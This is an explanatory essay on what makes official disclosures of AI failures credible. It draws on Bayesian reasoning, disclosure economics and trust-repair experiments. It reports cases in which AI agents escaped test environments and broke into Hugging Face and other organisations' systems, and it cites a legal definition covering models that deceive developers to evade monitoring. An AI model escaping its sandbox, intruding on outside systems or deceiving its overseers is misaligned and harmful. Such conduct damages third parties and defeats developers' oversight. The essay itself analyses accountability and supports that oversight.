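# What Makes Official Disclosures of AI Failures Credible

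## What an official account of a failure claims, and why outsiders doubt it

In an official disclosure of an AI failure, a company, government agency or armed force tells the public or a regulator that its own system or operation went wrong. A chatbot may have given dangerous advice, for example, or a weapon may have hit the wrong target. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one such disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's employees missed the intrusion for several days.

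The organisation that issues such a statement usually has the most to lose from a full account and holds most of the evidence. Outsiders want the account anyway, partly because they hope to learn from it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked the company for "far more details" for that reason, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. A statement's credibility is how far a well-informed listener has reason to believe it, given who made it and what could expose it as false.

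### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it; a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Many official definitions of an incident are narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that they differ on whether harm must have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm" and requires only that someone allege it.

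Laws differ in a similar way. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident". Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, a "critical safety incident" can occur without anyone being hurt. It is enough for a model to deceive its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

How a developer defines an incident affects what its disclosures reveal. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) escapes its test environment five times and does no damage. If the developer defines incidents by harm, it could truthfully report none. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses like these, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

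### Trust and trustworthiness

Companies that disclose a failure often say they want to rebuild trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for more than two decades that this is the wrong aim. Trust is the listener's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is whether the speaker is in fact honest, competent and reliable. People can place great trust in someone who is not trustworthy. O'Neill's talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. O'Neill (2013) writes in *How to trust intelligently* that sensible people want "well-directed trust and mistrust".

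Well-directed trust is also specific. In the Reith lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) described a patient who trusts a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, it may be reasonable to believe a company's engineers about which server an agent entered, but to doubt the same company about whether its managers had dismissed a warning.

O'Neill also held that no system can remove the need for trust. Complete proof would make trust unnecessary, but proof is always incomplete. When auditors check the accounts, for example, somebody still has to trust the auditors. Outside checks can still be useful, because an imperfect check can be informative. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* makes a modest case for audit, arguing that good audit can reveal both trustworthiness and untrustworthiness, and so gives people reasons to grant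 or refuse trust.

O'Neill warns against bad checks, in which officials judge institutions by indicators that are easy to count and the institutions learn to improve those indicators rather than their work. If regulators judged a company by how many incidents it reported, the company would have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents.

A statement's credibility depends on whether others could show it to be false, as well as on the speaker's character. A company with a poor record may be quite believable on a point that its victims could quickly refute, and even an honest company's statement may deserve little confidence if nobody could ever contradict it.

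### The claims inside a disclosure

Even a short disclosure makes several claims: that the event happened, when the organisation knew about it, how far it reached, who it harmed, what caused it, that the account omits nothing important, and that the organisation has fixed the problem. Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others.

The claim that a failure happened is often the easiest to check, provided the failure affected someone outside the company. Forlini recounted that Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July 2026, before it knew whose models were responsible, and that OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July. Outsiders don't see failures that stay on a company's own servers. Chris Parker, a business professor interviewed by Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, compared the situation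 to product recalls, where a manufacturer sometimes finds a defect that neither customers nor regulators could observe.

The reach of a failure is harder to establish, because each affected party sees only its own part and nobody outside the organisation sees the total. The organisation may not see it either. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and developers who build on a model. They cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company can therefore understate the reach of a failure in good faith.

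Outsiders can check claims about who was harmed when the victims know what happened to them and reporters can find them. For example, the US military first defended its August 2021 drone strike in Kabul and later admitted that it had killed ten civilians. Diffuse harms are harder to check because the people who suffer them may never connect them to an AI system.

The evidence for when the organisation knew is mostly in internal messages and alerts. "Knew" is also ambiguous, since managers may have known of a danger long before they knew of an event. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relayed a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives about inadequate monitoring of models during tests, months before the intrusion. The newspaper had seen the messages. Outsiders have only the company's timeline unless messages like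 these leak or a court or regulator has the power to demand documents.

A failure has technical and organisational causes, and investigators need different records for each. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, called for a detailed transcript (the stored record of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions), asking among other things whether the top-level agent knew about its subagents' hacking. A transcript might well answer that question, but it would be much less useful for finding out why the test environment had a flaw or who approved the test. For that, an investigator needs the design decisions, risk assessments and approvals in the company's files.

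More than any other claim in an official account, the claim that nothing important is missing is easier to refute than to confirm. One important omission refutes it, but readers can't confirm it from the disclosure alone because they would need to see everything the author chose from. Outsiders can test a fix to a publicly released product, but they need the company's permission to test its internal safeguards. Even then, they can only show that the old failure no longer occurs under the conditions they tried.

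### Played down, or played up

When most organisations admit a failure, outsiders suspect that the truth is worse. Outsiders also suspect AI companies of exaggerating their failures, either because a frightening model is good advertising or because fear brings regulation that suits them.

Critics who accuse companies of playing down failures often object first to the wording. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to the phrase "going rogue" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, arguing that it shifts blame from the company that ran the experiment to the model. A critic quoted by The National (2026) made the same complaint. When OpenAI published the results of a wider review in September, Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, criticized the company for calling attacks "interactions" and for giving their scale only in an accompanying report, where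 it said it had notified "dozens of third parties". Anyone can check the wording, but the growth in reported cases is more ambiguous evidence, because a company that had been hiding cases and a company that had only just looked for them would both announce more.

Some outsiders suspected that the disclosure of the same incident was marketing. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought the incident made both companies look too good. Three months later, Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, criticized journalists for accepting the industry's version and argued that the agents had simply not been properly restricted.

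The claim that OpenAI staged the event is very weak. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, called it "ridiculous" on the grounds that the company had lost control of its models, they had hacked a partner, and law enforcement was involved. The victim's earlier report is also evidence against it. The column takes a milder claim more seriously, that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but argues that the gain probably couldn't outweigh the risk. That seems right about whether a company would want such an incident, but it doesn't settle how a company would describe one that had already happened. The company could exaggerate the model's brilliance and play down its staff's carelessness in the same statement, as Hutchins in effect accused OpenAI of doing.

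Since at least 2025, some outsiders have suspected AI companies of using alarming disclosures to promote regulation that favors them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models for a large cyber-espionage campaign with little human involvement. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused it of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, as The Stack reported. Meta had released open models of its own, so LeCun had a stake in the matter. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture", according to The Decoder. Disclosures do prompt calls for regulation. Senator Chris Murphy called for it after Anthropic's report, and Representative Greg Casar responded to OpenAI's by demanding mandatory safety testing and disclosure. But rules like Casar's would heavily burden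 the company whose failure prompted them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the charge of regulatory capture in an August 2026 post responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei said the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones, often through exemptions based on revenue or training costs. Outsiders can look for those exemptions in the proposals, although they cannot check the company's motives. Amodei also blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust", which he said companies could resolve only by delivering benefits such as new cures. Such benefits would show that a company is competent, but outsiders still would not know whether it is candid about its accidents.

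### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys confirm that many people distrust AI companies, but few surveys ask about honesty. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes one that came close, a nationally representative Morning Consult survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026. It measured agreement with 32 statements about US AI companies. Only 13% agreed that "they are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", and 12% that their leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy", while 33% agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". The 13% is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because even the most popular positive statement, about making information easier to access, got only 31% agreement. The gap between the 13% who agreed that the companies are upfront about risks and the 33% who agreed that they downplay concerns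 is better evidence.

The same survey asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who said an institution could be trusted minus the share who said it could not, was -14 for AI companies, -16 for law enforcement, -22 for state and local government and -28 for the federal government. A differently worded Morning Consult question, which asked whether people trusted particular AI brands "to do the right thing", produced an average of +8.5 across ten brands in April 2026. Many respondents gave no opinion, including 44% on OpenAI and 73% on Anthropic.

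Other polls support the gloomier of those results. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reported that 31% answered "not at all" when asked "Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly?" A CNBC poll asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, and at least 65% said no in every case, according to TechSpot. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that opinions of AI firms were mostly negative, but opinions of tobacco and gambling firms were far worse.

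In an Edelman poll reported by Fortune (2025), respondents were on average twice as likely to trust "someone like me" as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI. The question was about AI in general, though, and an ordinary person has no inside knowledge of why an agent escaped. Americans do seem to want outside checks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

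There is even less evidence about armed forces. Morning Consult's list of sixteen people and institutions did not include them. An earlier survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, covered concern about AI in the military, but not whether people believe a military's account of its own accidents.

No poll of this kind can show whether an organisation is trustworthy, or whether a particular disclosure is true. O'Neill also questions whether polls measure trust at all, because respondents have to average their judgements of particular people and tasks, and can say they mistrust something without acting on it. People who seriously doubt their tap water, for example, buy bottled water. Judged by their behaviour, Americans seem less suspicious than their poll answers suggest, since the share who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in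 May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. But although using a chatbot shows some confidence in the product, it is weak evidence of whether the user would believe its maker's report of an accident.

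## How much a statement from an interested party should change a listener's mind

When a company says that an incident was minor, a listener needs to know how often the company would have said the same about a serious one. If the answer is "almost as often", the statement is nearly worthless as evidence, even when it happens to be true. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic:

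posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that a claim is true before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the party is to make the statement if the claim is true as if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the listener's odds stay the same.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an incident was serious, and the organisation says it was minor. Suppose also that the organisation would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such incidents, 800 would be minor, and the organisation would call 760 of them minor. The other 200 would be serious, and it would call 120 of those minor too. So 120 of the 880 incidents it calls minor, or about 14%, would be serious. The statement lowers the listener's estimate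 only from 20% to about 14% because the organisation is only about 1.6 times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false (a likelihood ratio of 95/60).

Now suppose the organisation knows that outsiders would probably expose a false statement, so it would call a serious incident minor only 10% of the time. The ratio rises to 9.5, and the chance that the incident was serious falls to about 3%. The same words are stronger evidence in this case because the organisation had a reason to avoid them if they were false.

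Listeners can apply the same ratio and still disagree. Someone who starts out 60% sure that the incident was serious is still 49% sure after the weaker statement. The stronger statement lowers that to 14%, the same level the more trusting listener reached after the weaker one.

The 60% in the example includes honest mistakes as well as lies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running account of the July 2026 intrusion, says the company first saw it mainly as a security issue. OpenAI later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. A first account can be incomplete even if nobody lied. Mistakes and lies affect the calculation in the same way, but they need different remedies because the threat of exposure does nothing about an error that nobody has noticed.

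A developer's silence is also evidence about whether it had a serious incident. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer had one this year, that it never reports incidents that did not happen, and that it discloses half of its serious ones. If it stays silent, the chance that it had one falls to about 11%. If it instead discloses 90% of them, silence lowers the chance to about 2%. The share a developer discloses depends on both how many incidents it finds and how many of those it is willing to admit. Silence therefore leaves the same 11% chance whether the developer finds half of its incidents and discloses all of those, or finds them all and hides half.

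All these percentages are invented, and outsiders can rarely measure the real ones. Economists have built models that derive such percentages from what the speaker wants and what the listener can check.

### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. The receiver cannot check the sender's messages, and sending them has no direct effect on either side's payoff. Economists call this cheap talk. When the two sides' interests differ, the sender in effect reports only the broad category into which the truth falls.

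Suppose the severity of an incident runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the company always wants the public to think an incident was 10 points less severe than it was. The company cannot credibly give exact figures. If the public believed them, the company would report an incident of 50 as 40. The public would learn to add 10, and the company would then subtract more.

Two broad words can work, however. Suppose the company says "minor" for incidents below 70 and "serious" for those above. The public then estimates the middle of each range, 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". For an incident of exactly 70, the company would like the public to believe 60, which is equally far from both estimates, so it does not care which word it uses. It prefers "minor" for anything milder and "serious" for anything worse. The company therefore has no reason to break the pattern and the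 public has no reason to stop listening, but "minor" now covers 70% of the scale.

If the company wanted to subtract only 2 points, it could credibly use up to five categories. If it wanted to subtract 25 or more, its choice of category would give listeners no information, because it would choose the same one whatever had happened. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), parties with the same interests can tell each other everything, while messages between parties with directly opposed interests are no more useful than babbling.

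The public in this example knows the direction and size of the company's bias. With AI companies, outsiders disagree even about the direction, since some suspect them of playing failures down and others of playing them up. A listener who does not know the direction cannot correct for the bias by adding a few points.

### Reputation

Companies make repeated statements, so a lie today may make people less likely to believe them later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only from what the speaker does. The speaker becomes credible by being accurate repeatedly. This gives even a self-interested speaker a reason to tell the truth for a while, but the resulting credibility also makes a later lie more likely to be believed. At some point, the speaker may gain more from a single lie than from keeping that credibility.

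How much a good record proves depends on what a dishonest speaker would have done in the same situations. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic, and that an opportunist would tell the truth about small incidents 90% of the time. After ten accurate reports of small incidents, the listener should be about 74% sure that the developer is honest. If an opportunist would always tell the truth about small incidents, because it gains nothing by lying, the listener should still be only 50% sure after ten accurate reports. Accurate reports of small incidents are therefore weak evidence of how the same developer would describe a failure that could drive away its largest customers.

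### Silence as bad news

In cheap talk models, the speaker can claim anything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom examined the opposite case, in which the speaker can be vague or withhold facts but cannot misstate them. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom used the example of a salesman whose claims a buyer can verify, perhaps because the salesman can demonstrate the product or because the law punishes false advertising.

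Suppose that each AI developer has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with every grade equally common, and can either prove its grade or say nothing. If every developer said nothing, outsiders would guess the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would do better by publishing. The silent ones would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, so outsiders would lower their guess to 2, and developers with a 3 would publish. The guess would then fall to 1.5, and developers with a 2 would publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, would leave only developers with a 1 silent, so outsiders could infer their grade from their silence.

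Milgrom gives a shorter proof, which he credits in essence to Grossman. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as full disclosure would. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. The salesman has therefore hidden nothing that matters. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only what is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

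In a variation, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. People who read only a company's summary of a long incident report are in a similar position and could reasonably assume the same.

Milgrom states that the result depends on the buyer being able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong condition. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify what the salesman knows, but did not pursue it.

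### Not knowing what the speaker knew

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

Suppose a developer's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and there is a 50% chance that the developer knows its score. Some silent developers don't know their scores, which average 50, and the others are hiding a bad score. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, so they assume every silent developer has the average score of the two groups combined. A developer that knows its score therefore publishes it only if it is above that average, which works out to about 41. Developers that know they scored below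 41 stay silent, and outsiders treat them as if they had scored 41.

The range of low scores a developer can hide by staying silent shrinks slowly as it becomes more likely that the developer knows its score. If there is a 90% chance that it knows, it still hides any score below about 24. At 99%, it hides any score below about 9. Outsiders can treat silence as a full admission only when they are certain that the developer knows its score.

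*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extended the model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. A manager may then respond with information showing that matters are not as bad as investors feared, which reveals that he had been withholding it. Similarly, if a developer answered a leak within the hour by publishing a detailed and reassuring timeline, readers could infer that it had been withholding that information. That inference would be much weaker if the developer took a month, because it could have assembled the timeline after the leak.

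Officials can also take advantage of listeners' uncertainty about what they know. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, argue that listeners are often unsure what a witness knows as well as unsure of the facts, and that unravelling then stops working. They discuss the testimony of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives they still found unclear some ten years later.

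### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Unravelling also requires listeners who draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game much like the one about safety grades. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, receivers would have guessed 1 when the sender stayed silent, and senders with a 2 or more would have revealed their numbers.

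Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders took advantage of this. For example, if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, a sender holding a 2 does better by hiding it.

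The receivers knew that every sender had seen a number, so they could not have been allowing for senders who had nothing to report. Outsiders judging an AI developer do have to allow for the possibility that it has nothing to report, which gives them another reason to be lenient. They also get much less feedback than people in a laboratory, because if a company successfully hides an incident, nobody learns that its silence was misleading. But the experiment used small stakes and an abstract task, so it is better evidence that people make this mistake than of how often regulators or journalists make it.

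### A developer that may not have looked

All the models except Dye's and its extensions assume that the speaker knows the truth, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic did not. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest intrusion dated from April, and two of the organisations had not noticed, according to the company, as relayed by the website The State of AI.

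By Anthropic's account, its silence between April and July was not concealment. But the silence was almost useless as evidence of safety, because the company would have said nothing whether or not the intrusions had happened.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the July scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

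Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the wider search worked. A search that catches 90% of incidents would catch all four about 66% of the time, and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. That ratio overstates the evidence because the four cases were not an independent test. They all came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search, so the search could find all four reliably and still miss an incident of another kind. Planting unfamiliar test cases in the transcripts would be a better check, especially if an outsider chose them.

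In Dye's model, chance determines whether managers have information, but an AI developer decides whether to search for it. If the developer finds an incident, it must choose whether to disclose it, and employees might leak it. If it reports finding nothing, outsiders have little reason to believe it unless they can see how thorough the search was. A self-interested developer may therefore prefer not to look. Anthropic did look, and admitted incidents that most of the victims had not noticed. This counts in its favour, though somewhat less because OpenAI's announcement had already made it likely that people would ask. Anthropic urged other AI labs to carry out similar reviews, but outsiders can infer little from a lab's silence since then unless they know whether it did one.

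The models also represent the speaker as a single mind. In a large company, an engineer may have seen an alert that never reached the people who write its statements. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. A spokesperson who says "we were not aware" may be sincerely describing what executives knew when others in the company knew more, so listeners need to know whose knowledge the statement covers.

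### What makes a statement more informative

Real disclosures fall somewhere between cheap talk and claims that the speaker cannot falsify. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as the extremes of a continuum. Between them, speakers can lie but face a penalty for it, and the size of that penalty affects how informative their statements are.

Suppose falsely calling an incident minor would save a company $10 million in lost business, and being caught would cost it $40 million. The lie is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 25%. Victims, leaks and inspectors can make it unprofitable by raising that chance, and laws that punish omissions can do so by raising the cost of being caught. Even a huge penalty won't deter a lie that nobody could discover. The risk of exposure also deters lying only if the company expects it when it speaks, so a leak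 it didn't foresee can show that a statement was false but couldn't have influenced what the company said.

Deterrence can raise credibility only so far, because it does not prevent honest mistakes. If a company would sincerely misjudge 10% of serious incidents as minor, even a perfect deterrent cannot raise the ratio in the opening example above 9.5, and raising it further requires a better investigation.

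Detail makes a statement more credible when someone outside the company could contradict it. If a company says "the agent entered one server on 9 July and copied two files" rather than "the agent had limited access", the server's owner can compare the claim with its own logs. Suppose a company telling the truth would offer such a detail 80% of the time, and one hiding a serious incident would do so only 20% of the time. The detail then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the company telling the truth. Adding it to the weaker statement in the opening example lowers the chance of a serious incident from about 14% to about 4%. A second detail that the same log would confirm adds much less, because a company that had already risked contradiction on the first would be taking little extra risk. Details that nobody outside the company could check add almost nothing, however precise they sound.

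Admissions usually deserve more belief than reassurances. The organisation in the opening example calls a serious incident minor 60% of the time, so if it always uses one word or the other, it admits that an incident is serious 40% of the time. It calls a minor incident serious only 5% of the time. An admission is therefore eight times as likely when the incident is serious as when it is minor, and it raises the listener's estimate of the chance that the incident is serious from 20% to about 67%. A reassurance lowers the same 20% estimate by only six points.

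That advantage disappears if the speaker gains from sounding alarming. If the organisation would also exaggerate 30% of its minor incidents, its admission raises the listener's estimate only from 20% to 25%. Critics who think AI companies use frightening disclosures to advertise their models' power should therefore discount the frightening parts. They have much less reason to discount an admission that staff misconfigured a test or ignored a warning, because that makes the company look careless without making its models look more capable.

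## What experiments show about trust after a failure

Psychologists have tested how people respond when someone who has let them down apologises, denies the charge, makes a promise or agrees to inspection. Their experiments measure trust, so they can show whether a response persuades people, but not whether it should. None of the experiments below involved an AI developer. Most had students play games or showed them stories about a company, a politician or a job applicant.

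Slovic (1993) argues in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In Slovic's research on nuclear energy, bad news lowered people's trust far more than good news raised it. Some of that asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year and a badly run one has a 10% chance. An accident is ten times as likely at the badly run plant, but a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely at the well-run plant. It would take about 24 accident-free years to cancel the evidence of one accident.

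Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, one on the nuclear power industry and one on the food supply, in which people's responses depended on their initial trust as well as on the news. All three relied on questionnaires, so the respondents had nothing at stake.

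### When a lie comes with the failure

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the effect of bad behaviour from the effect of lying about it. In the experiment, 262 people, almost all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with an anonymous partner. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before the first two rounds, half the participants also received notes in which the partner falsely promised to return $12.

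Among participants who received no further messages, those who had received the false notes and those who had not were equally reluctant to pass money in round 3. A gap then opened as the partner behaved well. In the researchers' fitted model, participants who had received the false notes were about 15 percentage points less likely to pass in round 4, 30 points in round 5 and 36 points in round 6. The lies seem to have made the partner's later good behaviour less convincing. The model's long-run gap of 37 points is an extrapolation, since the game ended after seven rounds.

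Before round 3, some participants received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time. The promise raised the chance of passing in that round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 points after the false notes. By round 6, the promise no longer made a significant difference even to participants who had not received false notes, because the partner's conduct had restored their trust even without a promise. An apology without a promise ("I really screwed up") had no significant effect at any stage, but it included no explanation or offer of compensation.

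The researchers calculated that a deceptive partner would have earned an average of $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a merely selfish one. Over the next four rounds, the deceptive partner would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48, and so would have earned less in total over the six rounds. Sobel's model of reputation has the same trade-off, but the liar in it may choose to lie when little future business is at stake.

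Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours the recovery of trust. Even participants who had kept the money learned what the partner would have returned, so everyone saw the good behaviour. Someone who has stopped using a company's products or reading its statements may never see the company's good behaviour. The experiment also removed any doubt about whether the partner had lied. When a company's first account of an accident turns out to be false, outsiders often can't tell whether it was a lie or a mistake. An honest company therefore has a good reason to say early which parts of its account it has not yet confirmed.

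### Admitting incompetence, denying dishonesty

Whether an apology works better than a denial depends on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a tax accountant's job interview. The interviewer mentioned a report that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version the applicant had supposedly not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had supposedly done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

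A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. The students' average ratings of her integrity, out of 7, were as follows.

| What the students knew | Accusation | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven report | Incompetence | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Unproven report | Dishonesty | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Ruling: guilty | Incompetence | 4.60 | 2.62 |
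| Ruling: guilty | Dishonesty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Ruling: innocent | Incompetence | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Ruling: innocent | Dishonesty | 3.39 | 5.30 |

Kim and colleagues explain why apologies work better after a failure of competence than after dishonesty. People expect even a competent person to perform poorly sometimes, so they conclude little from one failure, and an apology suggests that the person will do better next time. But most people assume that honest people don't cheat, so they take a single dishonest act as evidence of a dishonest character. An apology for dishonesty confirms that judgment, and people give little weight to its promise of reform.

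The fourth row of the table is the most troubling. When the ruling showed that the applicant had cheated on purpose, students rated her integrity about equally low whether she had apologized or denied it. They were still less willing to hire her after a denial (2.82) than after an apology (4.07). Before any proof, willingness to hire her was higher after a denial (4.45) than after an apology (3.57). Based on these ratings, a guilty applicant who wanted the job would do better to deny deliberate cheating only if the chance of proof was below about 41%, though this estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of students.

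The results also complicate the argument that admissions are credible because they go against the speaker's interest. The students' response to the same inaccurate tax return depended on which explanation they heard. If outsiders suspect that an AI company's executives knowingly ignored a warning, admitting that staff carelessly misconfigured a test may be the least damaging explanation the company can give. Before giving it credit for candour, a listener should ask what worse explanation the admission replaces.

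### The objection that openness costs trust

If denial can work better than confession, organisations that need public confidence should perhaps be less open. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) provides some of the best evidence for this objection to openness. In the experiment, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read newspaper stories about a fictitious energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In some versions, the allegations were unproven and the supposed recipients denied them. In others, hidden-camera footage showed an official taking a bribe from one of the company's executives. The company then either apologised or called the claims groundless.

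Students who had read about the footage rated the company's integrity at 3.16 out of 7 after a denial and 2.43 after an apology, although the researchers had expected the footage to make denial backfire. The students' ratings of the company's ability and their willingness to rely on it were about the same after either response. When the evidence was weak, denial did better than apology on every measure.

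There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The students rated the evidence in the footage version at only 4.84 out of 7 for strength, so many of them still had some doubt. They came mostly from a country with little corruption and high trust in its courts, and may have thought a Swedish company was unlikely to tell a lie that the courts would probably catch. They also answered immediately, with no later investigation to contradict the denial.

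Even so, denial can work for a while. Whether that counts against openness depends on whether the trust it preserves is deserved. The company that apologised had admitted paying bribes, so the students were right to think less of it. The company that denied the charge despite the footage had probably paid bribes too. Much of the extra trust it kept was therefore undeserved, and people who relied on it would have been exposed to a dishonest firm. In such a case, losing trust harms the organisation but protects everyone else.

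Openness can also make a developer lose trust unfairly. Imagine two AI developers whose agents each escape a test environment ten times in a year. One searches thoroughly and reports all ten escapes, while the other finds and reports only two. A reader who only counts reports will conclude that the first developer is five times as dangerous, although the two are equally dangerous and the first knows more about its own systems. Keeping the reports secret would protect the careful developer, but it would leave the public ignorant of both developers' failures. Telling readers how thoroughly each developer searched would correct the mistake.

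The objection is stronger for products that do more good than harm. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen et al., 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but protected their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance and left people less trusting.

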